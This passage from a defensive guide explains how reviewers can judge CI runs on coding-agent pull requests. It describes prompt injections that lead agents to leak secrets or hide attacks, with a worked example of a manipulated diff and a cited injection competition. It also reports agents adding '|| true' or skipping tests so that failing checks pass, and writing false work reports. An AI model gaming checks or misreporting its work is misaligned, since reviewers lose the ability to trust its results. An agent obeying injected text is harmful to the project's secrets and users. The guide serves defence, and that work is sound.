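Referring to an action by tag is therefore risky, but it is weak evidence that someone manipulated the agent. The scan of PyPI projects found unpinned actions in 85,774 repositories, and an agent that copies the usual example from an action's documentation will normally copy a tag. For a well-known action, the reviewer can simply ask for a commit identifier. An action from an unfamiliar account deserves a closer look at who owns it, what its code does and why the task needs it.

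Replacing an existing commit identifier with a tag is harder to justify. The agent may only have been updating the version, but the change removes a protection that somebody added deliberately.

A commit identifier needs checking too. Scientific Python, a community that publishes development guides, warns that GitHub also accepts identifiers of commits that exist only in a fork of the action. A line can therefore begin with `actions/checkout@` and still run a stranger's code. The version number after the `#` is just a comment, and GitHub doesn't compare it with the commit. This command prints the commit that a tag currently refers to:

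```text
gh api repos/<owner>/<action>/commits/<tag> --jq .sha
```

If the result matches the identifier in the diff, the commit is the one the action's owner published under that tag. An attacker could still control the owner's account, so a tag that moved yesterday warrants the same wait as a package released yesterday.

Pinning has two drawbacks. A pinned action may call other actions by their tags, though GitHub's new lockfiles for workflows should fix this. Pinned workflows also don't receive security fixes automatically. In July 2026 GitHub planned to add the new `actions/checkout` protection to the older versions it still supported. Workflows that used a tag such as `v4` would get it automatically, but someone would have to update workflows pinned to a commit identifier. Pinning is still the better choice when somebody keeps the identifiers current, because the project can review each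 new version before running it.

### Shell steps and text from outsiders

A script that a workflow downloads and passes directly to the shell can change after the review. Many respectable tools have official instructions that use this method, so the reviewer should compare the address with the one in the tool's documentation and ask for a fixed version with a checksum where the tool offers one.

A command that downloads and runs code may be in a script that the workflow calls, rather than in the workflow file. StepSecurity describes an attack on the Akri project in which the attacker added such a command near the top of `version.sh`, a script the workflow already called.

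Text that outsiders can write is a less obvious danger. GitHub replaces each expression inside `${{ }}` with its value before the shell starts. If a `run` step contains an expression for an issue's title, the title becomes part of the program. Suppose an agent adds this line so that the log shows which issue started the workflow:

```yaml
- run: echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

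Whoever writes the title can close the quotation and add a command. The safe version does the same job but passes the title to the shell as data:

```yaml
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  run: echo "New issue: $TITLE"
```

An attacker tested many projects for this flaw on 1 September 2026. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report on the campaign, which researchers at the security company Radware discovered. They found 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, including those of Homebrew, mlflow and discord.js. The attacker posted all 83 within 45 minutes. Each contained a shell command meant to collect the runner's environment variables and send them to an outside server.

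Radware found evidence in the logs that the command had run in two cases. It could not determine whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code. Two is a small number, but trying took the attacker almost no effort, and the logs may not show every success.

The campaign also shows why people can't stop this attack by watching the comments. Radware's Gabi Nakibly said that a workflow starts within a second of the comment. Looking up the commenters would not have helped much either, because the comments came from 74 accounts, many with genuine development histories. A project has to prevent the attack when it reviews the workflow.

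The mistake is easy for a person or an agent to make. A post in *Reviewing GitHub Actions workflows & tokens*, a discussion on the Julia programming language's forum, describes a Python package whose workflow printed the text of each comment, probably for debugging. That line was enough for an attacker to run commands. In the PyPI scan, inserted text accounted for 27 of the 49 advisories, far more than any other flaw, although it appeared in only about a fifth as many repositories as excessive permissions did.

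An agent's pull request can trigger this flaw without changing a workflow. The agent writes the pull request's title, description and commit messages, and a prompt injection can influence them. If an existing `pull_request` workflow inserts the title into shell code, approving the run could execute a command that appears nowhere in the changed files. The reviewer should check the title and branch name for anything that looks like code. A team can also search its workflows once for places that insert such text into shell code and fix them.

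### AI agents inside workflows

A workflow can also run an AI agent as one of its steps, often to review pull requests or sort new issues. Adding one is normal. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) reports 9,265 current workflows of this kind, of which 38.4% seemed to be for reviews and 34.4% for sorting issues. But if the agent reads public comments, a stranger can try a prompt injection by posting a comment.

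Most projects restrict who can start these workflows, but few declare limits on what the agent can then do. Among the workflows that start from issues or comments, 85% restricted which accounts could trigger them, but only 19% stated the job token's permissions. Only 55% of the 327 workflows that used `pull_request_target` restricted which accounts could trigger them, although that is where the restriction matters most. Ogenrwot and colleagues examined the workflow files, not the runs, so a repository's settings may impose limits that their figures don't show.

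Restricting who can start the workflow also doesn't control everything the agent reads. Levi's *GitLost* describes a 2026 test in which a workflow started when an automation assigned an issue. The AI agent read the issue's title and text, could read the organisation's other repositories, and could post public comments. Researchers at the security company Noma got it to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment, despite GitHub's safeguards against this. The attack involved no shell command, and the agent needed no permission to change code.

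The reviewer should therefore consider the step's access as a whole. The risk is serious when an agent reads text from strangers, can reach private information and has a way to send it out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak Noma demonstrated. The permissions may not be obvious from the new lines, because an action can have broad defaults. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's action for running Claude Code by default gives its workflow read and write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

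Griffiths adds that a workflow should never execute the model's output as a shell command without validation, because a stranger who influences the model could then choose the command. She recommends separating the step that analyses text from the step that acts on the result, and requiring a person's approval between them for anything that affects production.

### Weakened checks

Some edits make CI less strict without giving anyone more access. Griffiths notes that agents sometimes make such edits just to get a failing check to pass, with no attacker involved.

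CI normally counts a step as passed if its command finishes with an exit code of zero. Adding `|| true` to a command makes it return zero even when it fails, and `continue-on-error: true` lets a job continue after a step fails. A new `if` condition can prevent a job from running, and GitHub reports a job skipped this way as successful. Outside the workflow file, an agent can mark a test as skipped, rename it so that the test runner no longer finds it, or lower the required test coverage.

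Edits to workflow files can make a passing check much less informative. Under `pull_request`, the workflow, the tests and their settings all come from the proposed version, so the agent supplies both the code and the check on it. For example, a step that runs `npm test || true` passes even when the tests fail, so a green tick tells the reviewer only that the runner reached that line.

Griffiths treats any weakening of CI as a reason to block the pull request until someone justifies it. That is a sensible rule for merging, but it shouldn't stop people from changing tests that are wrong. In the day-first example, an old test may check that the application reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March. The correct fix makes that test fail, so the agent has to change the expected date to 3 April. The task justifies that edit, but it wouldn't justify skipping the test or removing another one about leap years.

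A better check is to run the main branch's tests on the agent's code, using a temporary machine without credentials. The task should explain each failure. The reviewer can also run the new tests on the old code. Griffiths suggests requiring at least one of them to fail, since a test that passes both before and after the fix doesn't show that the fix works.

Weakened checks are usually a reason to refuse the merge but not the run, with two exceptions. The agent may have removed a security check that would have stopped the job before it installed a dangerous package. It may also have deleted an `if` condition that controlled who could start the job, which gives more people access to the job's secrets even though it looks like a simplification.

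### Reading the day-first workflow diff

The agent changed the day-first pull request's workflow as follows. (The action is fictional.)

```diff
 on:
   pull_request:
 permissions:
-  contents: read
+  contents: write
 jobs:
   test:
     runs-on: ubuntu-latest
     steps:
       - uses: actions/checkout@8f3c2d1 # v7
       - run: docker build .
       - run: npm ci
         env:
           NPM_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}
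-      - run: npm test
+      - uses: example-tools/locale-setup@v1
+        with:
+          token: ${{ secrets.RELEASE_TOKEN }}
+      - run: npm test || true
```

The `pull_request` trigger hasn't changed, but it means GitHub will use the proposed version of this file. Every edit below the trigger will take effect as soon as someone approves the run.

**`contents: write`** The job token could previously only read the repository, and now it can push commits. Running tests doesn't require that. Neither does posting a comment on a pull request, the usual innocent reason for adding write access, which needs `pull-requests: write`. The new permission applies to the whole job, including the tests that import the HTTP library from the outside server. By default, `actions/checkout` leaves the token available to later `git` commands, so that library might be able to use it.

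The name `example-tools/locale-setup@v1` suggests that the action changes the machine's regional settings, such as the date format, but these don't affect the order in which the parser reads the day and month. The account is unfamiliar, and its owner can change the code after the review because the version is a tag. The reviewer can read the action's source in a browser without running it.

The most serious line in the diff is the one that adds `secrets.RELEASE_TOKEN`. The old workflow loaded only the token for private packages. The new line gives an unfamiliar action the credential that the project uses to publish releases, which an action that adjusts regional settings doesn't need. Because Copilot's branch is inside the repository, GitHub would supply the secret once someone approved the run. The reviewer can object to this line without understanding the action's code.

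**`npm test || true`** makes the step pass even when tests fail. The agent may have added it because a test kept failing on its own machine. It doesn't endanger the runner, but if the agent removed the other edits and left this one, a green result still wouldn't show whether the application reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April.

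## How much a warning sign proves, and how often reviewers look

The day-first pull request has workflow edits, a Dockerfile line and a lockfile entry that the task doesn't explain. Each is a warning sign, meaning a feature that is more likely to appear in a diff if someone manipulated the agent than if nobody did. But agents also make changes like these for innocent reasons, and the more often they do, the less a reviewer can conclude from seeing one.

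### How often ordinary pull requests contain these changes

Most of the available counts come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), because it includes diffs and reviews. Studies may therefore agree partly because they share data. Agents have also changed a lot since mid-2025.

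Ghaleb (2026) found in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* that 7.1% of the pull requests in this subset (2,383 of 33,580) edited CI configuration. The lower figure in the paper's abstract, 3.25%, is the share of all file changes that involved YAML, the format of workflow files. Only a third of those YAML changes affected CI, so CI files accounted for about 1.1% of file changes. A reviewer deciding on a whole pull request needs the 7.1%, because one workflow file among forty others can change what the run does.

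People edit workflows often too. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) covers 49,258 repositories over six years and reports that about 7% of workflows changed each week. Ghaleb's figure matches only by coincidence, since it counts pull requests rather than workflows per week, but both suggest that workflow edits are routine.

Some pull requests change both application code and infrastructure, as the day-first one does. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) reports that about 4.5% of merged agent pull requests did this, compared with 3.3% of those written by people, counting CI files as infrastructure.

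The figures for dependencies are harder to compare because they count changes rather than pull requests, and a single pull request that sets up a new project can contain dozens of changes. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 changes to declared dependencies in the agents' pull requests. In 924 (2.46%) of the 37,574 additions and updates, the agents chose a version with a vulnerability that was already public. The share for people was 1.64%, although the agents and people may have been doing different kinds of work. A fixed version existed in 87% of the agents' cases. Agents make this mistake often enough that a vulnerable version is poor evidence of an attack.

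Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 345 of 26,760 agent pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency. They covered four languages and ignored lockfiles. They counted 2,128 new dependencies, whereas the percentages from Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000 in largely the same collection. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that probably doesn't explain an elevenfold difference. Twist and Zhang found additions in just 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, which seems very low, so their method may have missed many. A team would need to count its own pull requests to get a reliable figure for its project.

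### From a sign to a probability

To work out what a workflow edit proves, a reviewer also needs to know how often agents follow prompt injections. That rate is unknown, so the example below relies on assumptions. A pull request is "injected" if the agent followed a prompt injection and "honest" otherwise.

- **Assumption:** 1 pull request in 10,000 is injected.
- **Assumption:** half of the injected ones edit a workflow file.
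- **From Ghaleb's count:** 7.1% of honest ones edit a workflow file.

Under these assumptions, 100 out of a million pull requests are injected, and 50 of those edit a workflow. About 71,000 of the 999,900 honest ones also edit a workflow. If a reviewer sees a workflow edit and knows nothing else, the probability of injection is 50 out of roughly 71,050, or about 0.07%. That is seven times the probability before seeing the edit, but about 1,400 honest pull requests edit a workflow for every injected one that does.

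The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

```text
P(injected | sign) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × h)

p = share of all pull requests that are injected
s = share of injected pull requests that show the sign
h = share of honest pull requests that show the sign
```

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, `s` divided by `h`. For any workflow edit, it is 0.5 divided by 0.071, or about 7.

A workflow edit is much stronger evidence of injection when the task doesn't explain it, because most honest workflow edits have an obvious reason. Suppose that only 0.5% of honest pull requests contain an unexplained workflow edit, and that all the injected edits are unexplained. About 5,000 honest pull requests then show the sign, along with the same 50 injected ones, so the probability that a pull request with the sign is injected rises to about 1%. Rereading the issue to check the edit takes a few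 minutes and raises the likelihood ratio to 100, fourteen times its value for a workflow edit alone.

These results depend heavily on the first assumption:

| Assumed share of injected pull requests | Probability after any workflow edit | Probability after an unexplained workflow edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 9% |

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a search for hidden text addressed to AI systems in the README files (the introductory pages) of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories. Only four contained an attack. That search would miss instructions written in plain sight, as well as attacks in the issues, comments and web pages that agents also read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the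 web. Neither count shows how many agents read the text or obeyed it. The rate of attacks must also vary greatly between projects, so a maintainer who knows that someone is targeting the project should assume a much higher rate.

The GitHub search also shows that looking for something rare can produce many false alarms. Of the 1,019 items labeled "attack" before manual review, reviewers confirmed 32 and decided that 830 were not relevant findings at all. They also found 11 attacks among items with a different label, so the first sorting had missed about a quarter of the 43 attacks they eventually confirmed.

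A sign can be strong even when injection is rare, if honest agents almost never produce it. In the day-first pull request, the lockfile gives an official package's name and version but points to a different file on an outside server. Suppose that 1 injected pull request in 10 does this, and 1 honest one in 100,000. If 100 of every million pull requests are injected, about ten injected and ten honest ones would show the sign, so the probability of injection given the sign would be about 50%. A reviewer can check the registry for the official checksum with a single command, and here would learn far more from that than from noticing that the lockfile changed.

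The ratings in the last column of this table are judgements based on how easily an honest agent could have made the change.

| Change in the diff | How common it is among agents | How strongly it points to injection |
|---|---|---|
| A version with a known vulnerability | 2.46% of additions and updates (Singla and colleagues' count) | Very weakly |
| Any edit to a CI file | 7.1% of pull requests (Ghaleb's count) | Weakly |
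| Application code and infrastructure together | About 4.5% of merged pull requests (Soualhi and Suleiman's count) | Weakly |
| A new dependency | 1.3% of pull requests, probably an undercount (Twist and Zhang's count) | Weakly |
| A workflow edit that the task doesn't explain | Unknown, 0.5% assumed here | Moderately |
| A secret passed to an unfamiliar action that doesn't need it | Unknown, probably rare | Strongly |
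| A different file under an official package's name and version | Unknown, probably very rare | Very strongly |

### Several signs in one diff

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs in the same diff can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a reviewer finds an unexplained workflow edit and an unexplained Dockerfile edit. Each appears in 0.5% of honest pull requests and half of injected ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 100. Multiplying them gives 10,000, which would raise the probability of injection from 1 in 10,000 to about 50%.

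That calculation assumes the two edits are unrelated in honest pull requests, and they probably aren't. An agent that can't get the tests to run may change both files while trying to fix the problem. If half of the honest pull requests with the unexplained workflow edit also have the Dockerfile edit, and the same is true of the injected ones, the second edit adds no evidence and the probability stays at 1%. The actual figure is probably between 1% and 50%, and the published counts don't narrow that range because they don't show how often unexplained edits occur together.

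A second warning sign adds the most evidence when the innocent explanation for the first doesn't cover it. In the day-first example, troubleshooting could explain both the Dockerfile line and the edit that makes failing tests pass, but not the altered package or passing the release token to an unfamiliar action. A reviewer should therefore look for a single innocent explanation for all the odd changes in the diff. If there is one, such as a move to a new package server, the reviewer may need to ask a colleague only one question.

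### Why a 1% chance can be enough

A reviewer can reasonably refuse to approve a run while believing that the agent is almost certainly honest. Suppose it takes half an hour to find out why an edit is there, and that if someone stole the release token, the team would need 100 hours to replace it, check every recent release and warn users. A 1% chance of losing 100 hours is an expected loss of one hour, which is more than the half hour it takes to ask.

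At 0.07%, the expected loss is about four minutes, which justifies spending two minutes reading each workflow edit but not half an hour investigating it. If the run can't reach any secrets and uses a temporary machine, the possible loss is much smaller, and a 1% chance may be acceptable.

The probability of injection also understates the danger. An agent that was not injected may have copied the unfamiliar action from a bad example, and the action's owner could still steal the token. For the person approving the run, what the code can do matters more than why the agent wrote it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on an industry meeting about software supply chains, notes that people can only infer the intent behind a commit from what it does, and that ordinary bugs can look much like malice.

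### Whether CI edits need extra scrutiny

Ghaleb concludes, more reassuringly, that most of the CI changes agents make may not need extra scrutiny. The main evidence comes from 99,930 CI runs, which succeeded 75.59% of the time for pull requests that edited GitHub Actions files and 74.87% for others, a difference that could be due to chance. Projects merged pull requests with CI edits slightly less often than others (67.77% against 71.80%).

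This is good evidence that agents can write working CI configuration, but not that the configuration is safe. A malicious workflow can send a token to an outside server, run the tests properly and still pass. The compromised Trivy action worked in much this way. Zacchiroli (2026) writes that existing CI pipelines cannot detect backdoors in code, and that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to put them into widely used projects.

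A build's result also comes too late to help the person approving the run. If the pull request has weakened the checks, a passing build may not show that the code works.

Ghaleb is probably right about the typical workflow edit, since more than 99.9% are not malicious under the assumptions above. But extra scrutiny is meant to catch the rare exception, and it usually means reading a few lines of YAML. That takes little work compared with replacing a stolen credential, so the security argument is stronger here, at least when the run can access something valuable.

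### Attacks that show none of these signs

The example assumes that half of injected pull requests don't change the workflow files, so a reviewer who approves runs after checking only those files would miss half of the injected pull requests. Finding no workflow edit lowers the probability of injection only from 0.01% to about 0.005%.

An injected instruction could also make an agent add a security flaw to ordinary application code, for example by leaving out a permission check. The changed files would fit the task, and the CI run might be harmless because the attacker would exploit the flaw only after the application was live. *CyberDual* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents hid exploitable bugs in routine maintenance and other AI agents reviewed the code. The three reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of the attacks.

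People often miss security flaws when they review code. In the online experiment in *Less is More* (2022), 150 participants reviewed code that contained two planted vulnerabilities. 37% found one and 53% found the other. Participants did significantly better when the instructions told them to look for security problems.

Reviewers are also more likely to find a flaw that looks familiar. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports that 81% of participants found a well-known kind of vulnerability that lets a user's input become a database command. Only 40% of those who reviewed code with a less recognisable flaw found it, although it was simple to fix. Many participants said they had missed the vulnerability because they were looking for other defects or had found some. This is a good reason to check a diff for danger to the runner before reading it again for mistakes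 in the date handling.

Both experiments used flaws in application code, so their percentages don't apply directly to hostile workflow or lockfile changes. Reviewers may notice a release token passed to an unfamiliar action more easily than a missing input check, but a single changed address in a collapsed lockfile diff is probably harder to notice than either.

A harmful change can also be split across commits. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), which summarises an earlier industry meeting, notes that a commit may look harmless alone but become malicious when combined with others. For example, an agent could add an unused script in one pull request and call it from a workflow in the next. The second diff would show only the call, so the reviewer would also need to open the unchanged script.

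### How often reviewers look

Warning signs are only useful if somebody reads the diff. Researchers have used the reviews and comments that GitHub records to measure how often this happens before a merge. Their figures don't show what people read before approving a CI run, so they are only indirect evidence about that decision.

Soualhi and Suleiman tested whether agents' pull requests get more attention when they change infrastructure as well as application code. They used two collections of pull requests that people or agents opened in June and July 2025 and that projects merged by the end of August. Pull requests that mix the two kinds of change tend to be larger, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers paired each mixed agent pull request with one from the same agent that changed only application code. Each pair also matched on the part of the project changed,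 the programming language family, the presence of tests, and the approximate number of application files changed. The researchers paired people's pull requests in the same way.

The table shows the share that projects merged without any recorded review or comment from a person other than the author.

| Merged pull requests | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
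| Agents, AIDev collection (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M collection (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M collection (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Adding infrastructure changes to a pull request slightly increased recorded attention in one collection and reduced it in the other, where the difference may be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that infrastructure changes make reviewers less careful. About half of these mixed agent pull requests were merged without any recorded outside review, compared with about a fifth of those written by people. Half of those unreviewed merges happened within about 30 minutes.

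Some of the gap could come from maintainers merging their own agents' work. To check this, Soualhi and Suleiman separately analyzed 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors. Reviewers looked at 82.7% of those by people and 63.6% of those by agents, so agents' work was a little under a quarter less likely to get a review. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of a review were 63.7% lower for agents. Odds are the number of reviewed pull requests divided by the number of unreviewed ones, so they fall by a larger percentage than the probability does.

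The study has several limits. It includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any that a reviewer read and rejected. All of its pull requests date from June and July 2025, and one of its two comparisons for agents uses only 80 pairs. In the AIDev collection, the file lists were missing for almost 95% of Claude Code's pull requests. Most importantly, GitHub doesn't record silent reading, so a maintainer who studies every line before merging looks the same in the data as one who reads nothing.

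### Why the review figures disagree

Other studies give very different figures, partly because they cover different projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev. Of the rest, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI systems. About 16% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human review.

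The difference in review rates between agents and people almost disappears within the same repositories, where 71.1% of agents' pull requests and 65.5% of people's had a review. A human reviewer took part in about 30% of each group, by Duma and colleagues' counts. The low overall rate may therefore have more to do with which projects use agents than with how reviewers treat agents' work. What people write in their comments still differs. Across the full set of agent pull requests, more than a quarter of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, and those aren't necessarily reviews.

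Review rates also vary by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that review records exist for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests but 51.2% of Copilot's. Codex opened about three quarters of the AIDev pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman studied and accounted for 90% of the unreviewed merges among them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests. A person had given feedback that led to changes or had added commits in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, but in only 1 of Codex's 167.

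In some projects, most agent pull requests get attention. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories where nearly all the agent pull requests came from Devin. Another account had reviewed or commented on 89% of the agent pull requests, compared with 95% of people's. These projects were also stricter with the agent. When nobody else had approved a pull request, they merged 12% of the agent's and 61% of people's.

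Reviewers may pay attention to a pull request's stated purpose. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched titles and descriptions for security terms and confirmed 1,293 security-related agent pull requests by hand. Projects took longer over these and merged them less often than others. An injected change would probably not attract the same caution, because nothing requires the agent to mention security. For example, the day-first pull request passes a release token to a stranger's action, but its description mentions only dates and a test.

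### Whether reviewers are becoming more careful

Newer data suggest that agent pull requests now go unreviewed less often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the full pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without a recorded human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share of about 14% for pull requests written by people. The figures from summer 2025 may therefore make current practice look worse than it is.

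But these reviews are often not independent. On average, 40.1% of a project's agent pull requests and 21.5% of its human ones involved only one person, either the pull request's author or the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this figure supports opposite conclusions, because the developer is a second person checking the work if the agent is the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool.

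The first view is partly right for approving a CI run. The developer who chose the issue didn't write the code, but can still notice a strange workflow edit and knows the task better than anyone. However, that developer may already trust the issue's text, so a colleague could be more likely to question it.

Frequent reviews aren't necessarily careful ones. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth of their experience to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of people's work in the same projects fell over the period. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found rising approval of agents' pull requests but no clear trend for people's.

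Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to approving agents' work. They can't rule out that the agents improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Agarwal and colleagues see their result as showing the opposite trend, but both results could be true, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes lighter.

Reviewers almost never find prompt injection, which gives them a reason to check for it less carefully. Under the assumptions used earlier, a reviewer who approved 1,000 pull requests with workflow edits without reading them would have about an even chance of never approving an injected one.

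## Deciding whether to approve the run

Reviewers rarely see an injected pull request, so it helps to decide in advance how to handle an odd change. They can approve the run, ask for the change to be removed or moved to its own pull request, run the code in an environment without secrets or network access, or refuse approval and investigate. The choice depends on what the run can access and whether the task explains the changes.

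A task explains a change only if someone the team trusts asked for that change or for something that requires it. If a stranger writes an issue requesting a setup script and the agent adds one, the script matches the issue even though nobody on the team wanted it.

| Decision | What the run can reach | The changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Secrets, a writable token or internal systems | The task explains all of them, and the reviewer has checked them |
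| Approve, and object before the merge | No secrets, a read-only token and a temporary machine | Some are unexplained, but none looks hostile |
| Ask for removal or a separate pull request | Anything valuable | One is unexplained but has a plausible innocent reason |
| Run without secrets or network access | Anything valuable | The task explains them, but the reviewer can't check them by reading |
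| Refuse and investigate | Anything | One gives a credential, or control over what executes, to someone with no reason to have it |

Some pull requests won't fit neatly into a row. TechRepublic advises teams to escalate unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue. A reviewer can hold the run until a colleague who knows the deployment can look at it.

If the reviewer asks for something to be removed, Copilot, not a person, should remove it, because a person's push may start CI on the rest of the branch without approval.

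### Running the code without secrets or network access

GitHub's approval button starts the project's ordinary workflows with their ordinary access. To withhold the secrets, the reviewer has to run the code elsewhere, such as on a temporary virtual machine that holds no credentials. For the web application, `npm ci --ignore-scripts` downloads the packages without running their install scripts. The tests can then run in a container with no network:

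```text
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD:/work" -w /work <image> npm test
```

If the project needs a token to install private packages, someone can install them from the main branch, then delete the token before copying in the agent's files. Tests that contact other services will fail, and the reviewer has to discount those failures.

A passing isolated run shows that the code probably works, but not that it is safe. Merging the branch may start workflows on the main branch with full access to secrets, so reviewers still need to decide whether the code is safe before merging. An isolated run is most useful for finding out whether a large pull request is worth reading thoroughly.

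### The same change under different tasks

The reviewer should refuse to run the day-first pull request because it gives the release token to an unfamiliar action and replaces an official package with a different file from an outside server. Asking Copilot to delete those lines and approving the rest would be a mistake, because whatever misled the agent is probably still there for the next session to read. The team should close the pull request, find what misled the agent, and then open a new pull request that changes the parser and its test.

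A pull request with fewer odd changes would call for a milder decision. If `npm test || true` were the only odd change, the reviewer could approve the run and object to it before the merge. If the only one were a Dockerfile line that installed time-zone data from the operating system's usual source, that line could go into a separate pull request.

**A requested upgrade.** Suppose a maintainer had instead asked Copilot to update `example-http` to 2.4.2 because the old version mishandles redirects. The lockfile shows the same version change as the day-first pull request, but this time the address is on npm's public registry and the checksum begins with `b3Lk`, as the registry's does. The release is three weeks old and adds no dependencies or install scripts. The reviewer can approve the run, even though it loads the token for private packages. If the lockfile pointed to `packages.example.net`,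 the reviewer should still refuse, because the request would explain the new version but not the different file.

Suppose a maintainer asks for a workflow that publishes a release when someone pushes a version tag. Copilot adds `release.yml`, which contains `contents: write` and `secrets.RELEASE_TOKEN`. Both were alarming in the day-first pull request, but publishing a release plausibly needs them. The new workflow starts only on version tags, so approving the tests doesn't start it. The test workflow hasn't changed, so the tests get neither the token nor the write permission. The reviewer can approve the run now and check the release steps closely before the merge.

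If Copilot had put both lines in `test.yml`, the task would justify that access for a release job but not for the tests. The reviewer should ask Copilot to move the lines and should not approve the run until it has.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

If a reviewer asks Copilot why the Dockerfile downloads a setup script, Copilot might answer that spreadsheet imports need time-zone data. It could give that answer whether it had followed an injected instruction in `docs/importing.md` or read a legitimate note there. Because the answer is about equally likely in both cases, it barely changes the probability of injection.

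A manipulated agent may also hide what happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did the harmful thing and its final response gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, and many of those models now have successors. Nobody questioned the models afterwards, so the competition shows that models can hide an attack, but not how often a direct question would expose it.

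Honest agents give unreliable accounts too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written about their own work in public projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them, with no attacker involved. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had disputed, 42 were faulty technical explanations, such as a claimed cause that the agent had never isolated. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A wrong or incomplete answer is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and a good answer is weak evidence against it.

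Asking the agent can still be useful, because agents sometimes back down. All the disputed claims in that set came from cases where the agent admitted or corrected the problem after a user challenged it. Yang and colleagues selected the cases for that reason, so they don't show how often this happens. It's best to ask for something the reviewer can check, such as which page called for the script. But mentioning `@copilot` on the pull request can also make Copilot start working on the branch again, so reading the session log is safer if the reviewer already suspects an injection.

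### What counts as independent confirmation

Confirmation is independent if it comes from a source that neither the agent nor the author of the suspicious text could have influenced. Examples are the registry's checksum, the word of the maintainer who set the task, and a tool's official documentation, provided the reviewer doesn't get there through a link in the pull request. Code comments, commit messages and new tests aren't independent, because the agent wrote them. The reviewer needs to check the history of a page in the project's own documentation before relying on it, as `docs/importing.md` shows.

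A second AI system may not review a pull request independently if it reads the first system's description of it. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that a pull request's description can sway AI reviewers, and that removing the description restored detection in all affected cases.

An AI checker misses some unfaithful claims even when it has the full record of a session. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra such records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them. A version with a structured checklist caught 86.98%. These were ordinary errors, and an attacker would presumably try to make a false claim harder to catch.

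The evidence also has to be about the right version of the code. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though real, was for an older commit.

### Approval applies to one commit

When GitHub (2021) introduced approval for first-time contributors' runs, it said that an approval covers "the current commit only" and that a new commit needs a new one. Copilot's pushes work in much the same way. The reviewer should note the commit identifier before reading the diff, and print it again just before clicking the button:

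```text
gh pr view <number> --json headRefOid --jq .headRefOid
```

If the identifier has changed, the branch now contains something the reviewer hasn't read. The reviewer can fetch the branch and run `git diff <old> <new>` to see what changed. The reviewer then has to judge all the code at the new commit, not only the diff, because a harmful change can be split across several commits.

The run's log will often show an identifier that matches neither commit. This is normal, because `pull_request` workflows usually test a trial merge of the branch into its target. GitHub gives that merge its own identifier and makes the branch's latest commit available to workflows as `github.event.pull_request.head.sha`. These commands print the two commits that went into the current trial merge:

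```text
git fetch origin pull/<number>/merge
git log -1 --format=%P FETCH_HEAD
```

The first is from the target branch, and the second should be the one the reviewer read.

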